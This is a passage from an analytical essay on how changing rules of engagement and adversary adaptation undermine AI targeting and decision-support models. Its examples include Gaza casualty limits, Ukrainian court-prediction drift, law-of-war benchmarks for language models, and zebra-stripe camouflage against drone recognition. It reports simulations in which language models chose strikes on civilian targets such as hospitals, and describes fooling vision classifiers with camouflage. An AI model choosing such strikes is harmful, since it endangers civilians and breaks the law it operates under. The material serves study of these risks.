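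One man's case shows how much the rest of the decision changed. In August 2014 the air force targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, at home. Officers telephoned two neighbours, then dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped. On October 10, 2023 the air force attacked him again, at his siblings' house and without warning. According to his brother, the strike killed him and 20 members of the extended family. He was a senior militant both times, but the house, the war and the rule on precautions had changed. The October 7 order had made roof warnings optional. A model trained on strikes from 2014 would have learned to propose a warning.

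The army acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement changed after October 7, but said its methods followed the law throughout. The specific numbers come from orders whose content the Times checked with officers familiar with them. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* and The Jerusalem Post reported the findings, but both relied on the Times investigation.

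The death tolls are consistent with a large change. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* highlights the group's count of 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times its count for any comparable period elsewhere. That figure does not isolate the effect of the casualty limit, because the army was also attacking many more targets, often with one-ton bombs, and estimating the number of people in a building less carefully.

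### An invented example

Suppose officers can approve strikes with up to 10 expected civilian deaths, and a model has learned to apply the same limit. Assume the expected number of deaths is known and nothing else affects the decision. Headquarters then lowers the limit to 1. Of the next 100 proposed strikes, 40 have 0 or 1 expected civilian deaths, 35 have between 2 and 10, and 25 have more than 10.

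The model approves all 75 strikes in the first two groups. The 35 in the second group, 47 percent of those approved, breach the new limit. Carrying them out would cause an expected 70 to 350 civilian deaths that the new order was meant to prevent. The model's decisions match the new rule in 65 of the 100 cases and the old rule in all 100, so a test on held-out decisions from the earlier period would still give it a perfect score.

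This is pure concept drift. If h is the number of expected deaths, and the limit falls from a to b, then

error rate = P(b < h ≤ a),

which is simply the share of proposals that fall between the two limits. The quality of the model does not appear in the formula. A larger model, or ten times as many decisions from the old period, would leave the 35 errors exactly where they were.

Two checks that might catch a change of terrain would miss a change in the civilian-harm rules. Software that compares incoming cases with the training data could detect snow-covered tanks if the training images all showed desert, but it would find the same mix of cases as before, because a file describing three expected deaths looks the same before and after the order. The model's confidence would not fall either, because a strike with three expected deaths was comfortably within the old limit.

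In practice, officers would hear of the new limit and stop proposing many of the strikes it forbids. If they withheld 30 of the 35, the model would receive 70 proposals and approve 45, of which 5 would breach the rule. The breach rate among its approvals would fall from 47 percent to 11 percent, even though the model had not improved. This protection disappears if software generates the proposals, because no officer then filters out the forbidden ones before they reach the model.

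Loosening the rule makes the model wrongly reject strikes. If it learned the limit of 1 and headquarters raises the limit to 10, it approves 40 strikes and rejects 60. None of its approvals breaches the new order, but it rejects 35 strikes that the order allows. The error rate is the same 35 percent as after tightening, but those errors killed people whom the current rule protects, while these make the army forgo attacks it has decided to permit. Whether forgoing them is bad depends on whether the newer rule is better.

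When Israel loosened its civilian-harm rules in October 2023, a model trained on earlier Gaza wars would have rejected many of the strikes that officers approved. If developers had retrained it on October's approvals, it would have been too permissive once Israel tightened the rules in November, though only for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

### Who counts as a fighter, and what counts as doubt

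A change to the numerical limit on expected civilian deaths is relatively easy to trace. If the old files record expected deaths, a developer can identify the cases that fall between the old and new limits, and only those cases have obsolete labels. It may even be possible to store the limit outside the model and reset it there.

Old labels are harder to update when a rule changes which categories of people count as targets. According to Kingsley, the October 7 order let officers treat lookouts as targets, along with money changers they thought were moving money for Hamas. Suppose an older file labels a money changer "not a target." The label does not show whether officers ruled him out because of his occupation, because the evidence was weak, or because his children were in the house. The order removed only the first of these reasons. To find out which labels to change, somebody would have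 to reassess the cases from their files, which may not contain enough information.

The effect also spreads to other parts of the decision. For example, a bomb might be expected to kill everyone in a building that holds one militant, two money changers and nine relatives. While money changers count as civilians, the strike would kill 11 civilians and exceed a limit of 10. Once the army counts them as targets, the same strike would kill 9 civilians and fall within the limit. A reviewer who looked only at the casualty limits would find no reason for the different answer, because the limit is still 10.

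Definitions can also vary between units of one army at the same time. Some Israeli officers told the Times they confirmed someone as a militant only after overhearing that person talk about belonging to Hamas's military wing. Three said that in other units, a listing in Lavender, the database described earlier, was enough. The army denies that this was its policy and says superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. If the officers are right, the label "confirmed militant" had two meanings at once, and sorting the training data by date would not separate them.

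Rules about doubt are harder still. Suppose officers used to propose attacks when they put the chance that a person was a fighter above 0.6, and after an order to presume civilian status they do so only when they put it above 0.9. The labels from cases between 0.6 and 0.9 are now obsolete, but nobody can pick them out unless officers wrote down their estimates at the time. The American presumption of 2023 does not state a number, so two careful officers could apply it differently and both believe they were following the manual.

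The near-certainty standard also limits the probability that any civilian dies, and no cutoff on expected deaths can reproduce that limit. Suppose one strike has a 5 percent chance of killing 20 civilians and otherwise kills none, for an expected 1 death, while a second has a 60 percent chance of killing one civilian, for an expected 0.6. A cutoff of 1 allows both strikes, and a cutoff of 0.8 allows only the second. If near certainty means at least a 95 percent chance that no civilian dies, only the first strike is allowed. A model trained to estimate only the average number of deaths could not apply this rule, because the average doesn't give the probability that no civilian dies. Lowering the cutoff would therefore not have been enough to move such a model from the cutoffs of 2010 to the standard of 2013, and it would have needed different training data.

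### Court decisions in wartime Ukraine

No army has published a test of a strike-approval model before and after a rule change. The closest measured case comes from courts. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) trained models to predict the outcomes of Ukrainian civil and commercial cases from three periods: before the war (2008–2013), after Russia annexed Crimea (2014–2021), and since the full-scale invasion (2022–2026).

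The data were about 428,000 decisions from Ukraine's public register. The models read the facts section of each decision and predicted whether the court granted the claim, granted it in part or dismissed it. Ovcharov used four versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that can be trained to sort text into categories. Two were general-purpose, with 278 million and 560 million parameters. The other two were the same sizes but had first been trained on a large multilingual collection of legal texts. Within each period, Ovcharov used the earliest 80 percent of decisions for training and the latest 10 percent for testing. Every model was then tested on all three periods.

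The scores are macro-F1. For each outcome, F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the three outcomes, written here as a percentage. Random guessing among three equally common outcomes would score about 33.

| Model | Training period | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
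| General, smaller | 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| General, smaller | 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| General, smaller | 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |
| General, larger | 2008–2013 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| General, larger | 2014–2021 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| General, larger | 2022–2026 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |
| Legal, smaller | 2008–2013 | 49.1 | 44.7 | 37.9 |
| Legal, larger | 2008–2013 | 54.2 | 45.8 | 42.0 |

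When the larger general model, trained on peacetime decisions, was tested on cases from the full-scale war, its score fell by 27.2 points, to only 8 points above guessing. The smaller model's score fell by 20.3 points.

Not all of this is due to outdated training. Both general models scored lowest on cases from the last period, even after training on decisions from that period. A fairer measure of staleness compares two models on the same wartime cases. The larger model scored 59.1 when trained on wartime decisions and 41.0 when trained on peacetime ones, a gap of 18.1 points. The other 9.1 points of the drop reflect the difference between its best peacetime and wartime conditions. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 13.4 points for staleness and 6.9 for harder cases. These are still large losses. (The paper gives two sets of scores for models tested on their own period, which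 differ by up to about three points, so small differences mean little.)

Training on legal texts did not solve the problem. The two legal models lost only 11.2 and 12.2 points between peacetime and the full-scale war, mainly because their peacetime scores were much lower. On the wartime cases, the smaller legal model did worse than its general counterpart, and the larger one did just one point better. Training first on Swiss court decisions helped more, raising the smaller general model's scores by 3 to 10 points in every period. But that model still lost 21.3 points from peacetime to wartime, compared with 20.3 without the Swiss cases. Broad legal training may therefore improve a model's scores without helping it keep up with changes over time.

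Training on new decisions from the same courts helped. When Ovcharov trained the general models on the three periods in order, their wartime scores rose by 16.5 and 19.0 points, to about the level of models trained on wartime decisions alone, and they did not get worse at peacetime cases. These results come from only two runs per model, and the last stage of training used 120,000 wartime decisions. A command that has had a new casualty limit for a month would have far fewer decisions to train on.

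Models trained on recent decisions also handled old cases well. On peacetime cases, the smaller general model did slightly better after training on wartime decisions than after training on peacetime ones. Ovcharov attributes this to the way law accumulates, with recent decisions referring to old statutes as well as new ones. Part of this explanation does not fit the data, because it mentions criminal charges of collaborating with the enemy and the dataset contains no criminal cases. Even if the explanation is broadly right, it would not apply to casualty limits, because a limit of 1 replaces a limit of 10 rather than adding to it. In the invented example, the model made 35 errors whichever way the limit changed.

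The comparison has other limits. The study did not isolate a change in the rules, because the invasion also changed which disputes reached court, which courts were working and what the documents said. The losses therefore combine covariate shift with concept drift. Judges write the facts section as part of the decision, so it may hint at the outcome, whereas officers prepare a target file before anyone approves the strike. The models were also weak. They could read only about the first few hundred words of each case, and a much simpler method based on word counts beat them in every period, scoring 86.5 on peacetime cases. In Ovcharov's earlier work, that method lost 27.9 points between peacetime and the full-scale war, so the loss may not be limited to one kind of model. Ovcharov did not test today's large language models, which may hold up better.

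The study therefore supports only the conclusion that a model that predicts official decisions can lose much of its accuracy when a war changes the conditions under which officials decide, and that general legal training does not prevent this. Its figures cannot be applied to targeting, where a single order can change a large share of the right answers overnight, or almost none of them if few proposals fall between the old limit and the new one.

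### Asking a language model what is reasonable

Large language models may seem to avoid the problem because they don't need training on past strikes. An officer could describe a case and ask whether an attack would be reasonable. Lawyers already ask a similar question about what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information.

Some evidence suggests that language models have learned what people consider reasonable. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel 2025) repeated three published experiments with language models in place of human subjects, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions about negligence, consent and contracts. Each session began with no memory of the others, so Arbel could randomly assign different versions of a case, as in an experiment with people. The models reproduced patterns one would not expect from legal textbooks. For example, like the human subjects,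 they judged negligence more by whether conduct was socially normal than by its costs and benefits.

Arbel attributes this to training on the same human discourse that people's own habits of judgment come from. That discourse was written in the past, so if most people's view of an acceptable civilian toll changes, a model trained before the change will keep giving the old majority's answer. The result is a democratic lag, in which decisions made with the model reflect a past majority's view instead of the current one's. The outdated standard here comes from the public instead of officers, and it is harder to date because the training text spans many years.

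Arbel's experiments support the first step of this argument, that models can reproduce ordinary judgments, but they were not designed to measure how quickly a model falls behind when opinion changes. Frequent retraining would shorten the lag for views that people express in public. It would help less with rules of engagement, because armies often keep them secret and a new limit may never appear in the model's training text.

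Arbel found that models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, and that their numerical answers could exaggerate some effects and understate others. This is a further weakness in targeting, where proportionality depends mostly on how much each factor matters. A model might correctly list the children in the building and the rank of the target as relevant, and still give them the wrong weights. The legal standard is also not based on the judgment of ordinary people, since most of them have never had to estimate the military value of a target. An officer can type the current casualty limit into the prompt, which may settle the cases that the limit covers. For strikes below the limit, the officer still has to decide whether the harm is excessive, and the model's answer would still depend on what people had written before its training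 ended.

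## Can the standard be kept separate from the model and reset?

An officer who approves a strike considers both what the army knows about the target and what the orders allow, but the label "approved" doesn't separate the two. Engineers usually handle changing rules by training a model only to estimate facts, such as what an object is and how many civilians are near it. Commanders write the limits in a separate list, which ordinary software applies to the estimates. When the rules change, commanders edit the list without changing the model.

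Resetting the standard separately from the model works well when only a number changes, as with most of the American and Israeli casualty limits. It works less well for military advantage, "excessive" harm and doubt about a person's status, because estimating those already involves a judgment about what matters.

### How the design works

The software would handle a proposed strike in five steps:

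1. One model estimates what the object is, or how likely the person is to be a fighter.
2. Another estimates civilian deaths, preferably as a set of probabilities and not just an average.
3. The software looks up the orders in force for that place, date and type of target.
4. It compares the estimates with the orders and lists the conditions that the strike meets or fails.
5. An officer with the required authority decides.

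Take a strike on a man who is 85 percent likely to be a fighter. There is a 70 percent chance that no civilian dies, a 20 percent chance that one dies and a 10 percent chance that four die. Expected deaths are

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6.

| Orders in force | Result for this strike |
|---|---|
| At least 80% certainty about status; up to 10 expected deaths | Meets both conditions |
| At least 80% certainty; 0 expected deaths without higher approval | Goes to a higher commander |
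| At least 90% certainty; up to 10 expected deaths | Fails on status |
| At least 80% certainty; at least a 95% chance that no civilian dies | Fails on risk to civilians |

The estimates are the same in every row. Nobody has to retrain anything, and good estimates would eliminate the 35 errors in the earlier example, where the limit fell from 10 to 1. The list can also hold an expiry time for a temporary permission and a running total for a daily cap. Before issuing an order, staff could apply it to last month's proposals to see how many results would change.

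The software checks only whether a strike complies with orders, which is a weaker test than whether it is legal. A strike expected to kill eight civilians passes a limit of ten whether the target is a headquarters or one man on a motorcycle.

### Where the facts already contain a norm

Military advantage depends on the commander's plan, which makes it hard for a model to estimate and compare with the expected harm. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal on Monday, when an enemy column has to cross it, and almost nothing on Wednesday, when the column has passed, even though the bridge looks the same on both days.

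Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, describes an existing computational model of the proportionality test. It gives numbers to civilian harm and to several kinds of advantage, including ground gained, disruption of the enemy and the safety of the attacker's own troops. It then multiplies them by weights for their relative importance. Reduced to one term on each side, and leaving out the probabilities, an attack is excessive if

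weight of harm × harm > weight of advantage × advantage.

If an attack's harm is 8 expected deaths and its advantage scores 40 points, the attack is excessive when one death weighs more than 5 points. Intelligence about the target cannot determine that weight. If commanders choose it, they reset the standard as the design intends, but they will have to defend a number that appears in no legal text. If developers instead fit it to past approvals, they put the frozen standard back into the part of the system that was supposed to be adjustable.

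The advantage score may also measure something other than military advantage. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human operator and an AI agent assessing proportionality together. The simulated military advantage falls below zero partly because the formula makes it depend on how much authority the AI has. Delegated authority may affect how well a team works, but it does not change what destroying a given target would achieve.

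Categories cause a similar problem. If the first model outputs only "fighter, 85 percent", commanders cannot use the list to exclude lookouts or money changers, because the model has merged them with everyone else it labels a fighter. A better design would output narrower descriptions, such as "carried a rifle on Tuesday" or "handles money for the group", and let commanders specify in their orders which of them count. This would have handled the Israeli redefinitions of October 2023, but only if developers had recorded those occupations beforehand. Some legal categories also depend on intent. According to Vestner, a civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in hostilities only if the act has a "belligerent nexus", a link to the fighting that depends heavily on what the person seems to intend. Vestner expects armies that use AI to infer intent from observable behaviour. A model would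 then need a rule about which behaviour indicates intent, and that rule is part of the norm.

Vestner suggests that an army could define the absence of doubt about a person's status as, for example, 80 percent certainty. An overconfident model, like the Air Force program described earlier, could report more certainty than that and still usually be wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated estimate doesn't show whether a little more surveillance could change it. One estimate of 85 percent may follow a week of surveillance, while another rests on a single phone record that an hour of watching could confirm or refute. Both pass the threshold, but a careful officer would watch for the hour first in the second case.

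That hour of watching is a precaution, and the law requires precautions only if they are feasible. Vestner again proposes a number, under which an army might treat a measure as not feasible if its chance of preventing civilian harm is below 20 percent and it conflicts sharply with military needs. But a warning with a 15 percent chance of saving 40 people saves 6 on average, while a change of bomb with a 60 percent chance of saving one person saves 0.6. A cutoff on the chance of success would exclude the warning and keep the change of bomb. Vestner also allows the calculation to include what the army would give up, and it could include the number of people at risk. The army would then have to decide how much to give up for each life saved instead of applying a simple limit.

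### Estimates learned from strikes the old rules allowed

Even a factual estimate can become unreliable when the rules change, because its training data was collected under the old rules. An army can learn how many people a strike killed only if it carried out the strike. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for the cases that earlier decisions selected. If the old limit was one expected death, the records will mostly describe strikes on isolated buildings, empty workshops and vehicles on open roads.

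Suppose that about one in ten registered residents died in those strikes, because officers waited until families had gone out. Headquarters then raises the limit to 20 deaths, and officers propose bombing an apartment block with 100 registered residents. Software that extends the old pattern would predict 10 deaths, well within the new limit. If the bomb falls at night and the building collapses, the true figure might be 60. The software would apply the new limit correctly, but its estimate would be unreliable because it came from strikes carried out under the old one.

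If the limit instead falls from 10 to 1, the old records cover the whole of the new range, but the estimates have to be finer. The model now has to distinguish a strike that would kill 0.5 people on average from one that would kill 2, because only the first is within the limit. Both were within the old limit, so nobody had much reason to test whether the model could tell them apart.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by getting data from sources other than strikes. Counting the people who enter and leave ordinary buildings shows how many are likely to be inside, and the count doesn't depend on what the rules allowed at the time. Estimating how many of them a particular bomb would kill is harder, though Vestner notes that American software already simulates the effects of weapons. The separated design is therefore more promising for civilian harm than for military advantage, because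 an army can at least collect the missing facts about civilian harm.

### Giving a language model the rules in words

Some orders, such as "Treat money changers as civilians unless they are carrying weapons," do not fit into a list of numbers. A large language model could receive that sentence in its prompt together with the facts of the case, and officers could change the rule by editing the sentence. This works only if the model applies the rule in the prompt even where its training favors a different answer.

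Language models do fairly well on questions about the standing rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ran from 81 to 95 percent. One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. The questions also don't supply the text of the rule, so a high score mostly reflects recall, and strong recall of an old rule could be a handicap when the rule changes.

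Models also tend to refuse openly illegal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment that gave eight models 322 prompts written to elicit violations of humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent of them. The paper calls this ability fragile, because the violations were obvious and real misuse would probably be better disguised.

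*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examines what models choose when nobody asks them about the law. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, all since superseded, in 90 simulations of an air war that begins with a surprise attack. There were 30 simulations per model, ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

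| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Each simulation allowed a maximum of 252 actions, and even LLaMA's strikes on civilian targets were only about 1.4 percent of that maximum. Civilian strikes became more common as the war went on. Across all three models, at least one country struck a civilian target in 2.5 percent of the first four turns and 25.3 percent of the last five. The differences between models in dual-use strikes were not statistically significant.

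Region did not significantly affect civilian strikes, but it did affect dual-use strikes. Gemini chose 82 percent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56 percent more in Eastern Europe. LLaMA chose 48 percent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. Only the name of the region differed between these scenarios. Dual-use strikes can be lawful, so these differences are not evidence of illegality. But a commander who issued one rule for all three regions would not expect the name alone to change the advice.

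In the published instructions, Drinkall told each model to treat its decisions as having real consequences for human lives, but did not state the law or set a casualty limit. The results therefore show the models' default tendencies, not whether they would follow a written rule. Drinkall also acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the actions on their list were strikes. The defaults still matter because a written rule would have to override them, and because an army that switched models could get different advice under the same orders.

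*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models more directly on the law, scoring whether their plans for 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945 complied with humanitarian law. Compliance ranged from 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 percent of the total. Models that named the relevant legal constraints more often also complied more often, and Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to recognize a constraint.

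If they are right, stating the rule in the prompt should help. Having models reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that could do so. Compressing the small Llama model, by storing its numbers at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision, cut its compliance from 31 to 7.5 percent. An army would therefore have to test the version it installs on field equipment.

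None of these experiments tested whether the answers change when a rule does. Researchers could easily test this for a numerical limit by giving a model the same 100 proposals twice, once with a limit of 10 expected deaths and once with a limit of 1. In the earlier invented set, 35 answers should change. If only 20 did, the model would be failing to apply the new limit in the other 15 cases. Testing a new definition of "fighter" would take more work, because lawyers would first have to agree on the right answers.

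### Models with adjustable values

Two officers with the same orders may weigh risk or fairness differently. Some researchers therefore want models whose values a user can adjust. The In the Moment programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has pursued this using medical triage, where experts often disagree about whom to treat first.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test, with code released under the programme's initials. The dataset has 62 triage scenarios, each testing one of six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who seem to deserve it. The researchers described an attribute in the prompt and told the model to act like someone with a high or low level of it. In a second version, they drew five answers under the "high" instruction and five under the "low"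 one. If they wanted high fairness, they counted each "high" answer as a vote for that choice and each "low" answer as a vote against it.

| Model and method | Matches the "high" answer | Matches the "low" answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, no instruction | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, instruction | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, instruction and voting | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| Falcon 7B, no instruction | 60.6% | 39.4% |
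| Falcon 7B, instruction and voting | 46.5% | 48.9% |

The larger Llama model became clearly adjustable, while Falcon hardly responded. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a case in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, the thief more seriously. With no instruction, the software selects the thief for treatment first. When set to high moral desert, it selects the other patient and cites that person's greater "moral merit".

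*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) comes closer to the separated design. A language model scores each possible answer once on every attribute, and a formula then picks the answer whose scores are closest to the user's chosen target. One of its benchmarks has six attributes with seven levels each, which makes 7^6 = 117,649 possible targets, and the same scores can be used for all of them. But the scores still depend on what the model learned to regard as fair or caring, and changing the target does not update that.

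This setting is very different from targeting. Hu and colleagues chose their attributes from psychology and interviews with triage experts, but the models did not learn from the past decisions of any medic or officer. The scenario writers also decided which answer was "high" or "low" and deliberately made the difference obvious. The results show that some models can follow an instruction to be fair when one option is plainly the fair one, but not that a model could weigh an ambiguous case as a particular commander would. Even the best model missed the requested answer about 15 percent of the time.

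The law also forbids some settings. A doctor may be able to defend giving priority to a deserving patient, but using a targeting model that gave less weight to civilians who seemed to support the enemy would break the rule that protects them. Any such control would therefore need limits that the commander could not change. It is also hard to say how many expected deaths "low risk aversion" permits, so an officer could not easily check whether the model had applied the setting correctly.

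### Should proportionality become more exact?

All of these designs require someone to state the legal terms more precisely than the law does. Many lawyers think this is a mistake. According to Vestner, Human Rights Watch and others have argued that the targeting rules cannot be quantified and that people must therefore always make the decisions. The 2023 US Law of War Manual says that proportionality often compares "unlike quantities and values", and the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein likened military advantage and civilian casualties to apples and oranges.

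A stronger objection in practice is that an officer who reads "6 expected deaths, limit 10" may assume the strike is acceptable and stop looking for a smaller bomb or a better hour that would reduce the expected deaths to 0. A death count also leaves out injuries and damaged homes, which the law includes in the harm to be weighed. Developers could add those to the formula, but they would need still more weights.

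Vestner is less troubled by exactness, and mostly predicts it rather than recommending it. Software needs numbers, so armies that use AI will have to decide what they mean by doubt or excessive harm. Vestner expects them to use the same definitions for decisions made without AI and to share them with allies, which could make the law clearer. States may resist because vague rules leave them more freedom, which is a fair reason to be suspicious when a government, rather than a humanitarian lawyer, defends vagueness.

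Some evidence suggests that exact terms make judgments more consistent. Li and colleagues had five language models judge whether plans in 27 of their scenarios were lawful. The models agreed with human experts 88.9 percent of the time on average (about 24 scenarios) when they used checklists written by military lawyers, and 71.1 percent (about 19) when they judged freely. Checklists also cut the share of lawful plans that the models wrongly judged unlawful from 20.0 to 6.2 percent. But an expert checklist is meant to produce agreement with experts, so if the experts' view of proportionality were outdated, the models would apply that view just as consistently.

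Exactness does not guarantee that a person sets the standard, either. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose that commanders choose ethical measures before a simulation and pick from a few plans at the end. In between, software sets the weights, because people could not judge so many simulated situations. They assume that acceptable ways to measure the ethical effects already exist. They also say that casualties should get less weight if they are high in every scenario, since they then do little to separate the options. That makes sense for ranking plans but is a poor guide to proportionality, because equally high casualties under every plan may be the reason to reject them all.

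One of the paper's formulas also appears to work against its stated aim. The weight of a measure is proportional to

E = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is each plan's share of the measure's total variance. Akay and colleagues write that a measure with similar variance under all plans should not get a high weight. Yet with two plans, equal shares give E = 1, while shares of 90 and 10 percent give E ≈ 0.47. If these are the only two measures, the first gets 68 percent of the weight and the second 32 percent. Anyone can find this problem with a calculator because the formula is written down, whereas a similar inconsistency in a commander's intuition might never come to light.

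A numerical limit is easier to defend as a reason to stop a strike than as a reason to approve one. If a strike over the limit always goes to a senior commander, overestimating the harm delays the strike and may mean losing the opportunity. When a strike is under the limit, an officer must still ask whether the harm is excessive and whether some precaution would reduce it. Critics fear that a busy officer will skip those questions, and resetting the limit would not prevent that.

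## What happens when adversaries adapt to the model?

Commanders can edit a casualty limit in minutes, but they can't control the enemy's behavior that way. An enemy can also react to the model, unlike jungle or the snow that lowered Maven's accuracy in Ukraine. An army that keeps losing trucks to strikes guided by a model has a reason to change its trucks, and to change them again after developers retrain the model. In this case, using the model causes the distribution shift, and the better the model works, the stronger the enemy's reason to adapt.

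### How a model changes its own data

Strategic classification is the study of people who alter the features a model judges them by. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between Jury, who designs a classifier, and Contestant, who knows about it and can change his features at a cost before it judges him. They had decisions about employment, education and health in mind. If x stands for Contestant's real features and x′ for the ones he shows, he picks the x′ that gives the largest value of

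benefit of the verdict on x′ − cost of changing x into x′.

Jury, the classifier, receives only the altered features x′ but must classify the original features x correctly. A loan applicant will make a change that takes little effort and improves his score. A driver carrying ammunition may be killed if the model judges him a target, so almost any disguise available to him is worth using.

An enemy can sometimes learn about an army's classifiers even though armies do not publish them. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted, still-readable object-recognition software in a drone's wreckage. Even without such a find, soldiers can see which of their vehicles get hit.

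The classical game assumes that Contestant can change his appearance but not the right answer about him. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) says this assumption is often too restrictive, because the same action can change both. A student who studies to pass a test may also become a better student. In war, a soldier who borrows a family car looks different but is still a soldier, while a civilian who fills his car with fuel for the army has changed what the car is used for, and perhaps whether it is a lawful target.

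Performative prediction is a broader idea, which covers any prediction that influences what it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give traffic forecasts as an example, since they affect which roads drivers take. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the distribution of cases that a model meets after its deployment, where θ stands for the model's trained internal numbers. Developers want to minimise the performative risk,

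PR(θ) = average error of model θ on cases from D(θ),

but they have to train on cases collected before they deployed θ. They can retrain on D(θ) once the new cases come in, but deploying the retrained model changes the cases again.

The cycle may end at a performatively stable model, which is already the best one for the data that its own use produces. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that another model may still have a lower performative risk. Suppose fighters end up looking exactly like civilians and make up a tenth of the people on a road. If developers count missed fighters and wrongly flagged civilians equally, the best they can do is a model that flags nobody, which is stable but useless for finding fighters.

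An enemy can adapt to a model without knowing that it exists. Suppose an army has 80 military trucks and 20 civilian cars on a road, and strikes guided by a model destroy 90 percent of the trucks and 10 percent of the cars. The army then has 8 trucks and 18 cars. Civilian cars have gone from 20 to 69 percent of its vehicles, even though no driver has changed their behavior.

### An invented example

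Of 1,000 vehicles on a road, 100 are hostile and 900 are civilian. A model flags 90 of the hostile ones and 45 of the civilian ones. Fighters then switch to civilian vehicles, and the model flags only 40 of the 100 hostile ones. To catch some of the hostile vehicles it now misses, operators lower the score at which the model flags a vehicle.

| Stage | Hostile vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right | Chance that a civilian vehicle gets flagged |
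|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 90 | 45 | 67% | 5% |
| After the switch | 40 | 45 | 47% | 5% |
| After operators lower the threshold | 70 | 135 | 34% | 15% |

The switch alone makes each flag less reliable, though the model flags no more civilians than before. An officer who trusts the flags as much as before will now be wrong more than half the time. Lowering the threshold makes the model flag 30 more hostile vehicles and 90 more civilian ones. Compared with the start, a fighter's chance of being flagged has fallen from 90 to 70 percent, while a civilian's has tripled. The adaptation has therefore put civilians at greater risk, although they are driving the same vehicles on the same road as before.

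The operators could instead have left the threshold alone and let 60 hostile vehicles through, or lowered it and spent more staff time watching each of the 205 flagged vehicles before deciding on a strike. Israeli officers have described lowering Lavender's threshold when targets ran short, which suggests that an army under pressure may accept neither the missed targets nor the extra staff time.

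Civilian applications have a similar problem. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Milli and colleagues that making a classifier robust to manipulation can burden some people more than others. If a bank raises its required score because some applicants inflate theirs, honest applicants who can't raise their own lose out. Similarly, an army can give its drivers different vehicles, but a farmer probably has only one truck.

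### Paint, decoys and civilian trucks in Ukraine

The clearest recent case of adaptation to AI is the zebra stripes painted on Russian trucks, which pro-Russian bloggers have been showing since late May 2026. The drone-warfare scholar James Patton Rogers, quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), thinks the purpose is "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting". Russian vehicles often share a camouflage scheme, and recognition models learn that scheme as part of the pattern, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026).

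Any one camouflage pattern probably works only for a while. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin says developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The Russians could then change the paint, "and the cycle starts again". This is the retraining cycle of performative prediction, with one side changing D(θ) on purpose.

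Nobody has published detection rates for striped and plain trucks, so it is unknown how much the stripes reduce detection. It is also unclear how much the drones rely on AI. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) could not establish what part AI plays in the strike decisions of the Hornet, a drone that Ukraine uses against Russian convoys. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) reported in July that remote human operators still flew battlefield drones. An operator would presumably still recognise a striped truck on a screen.

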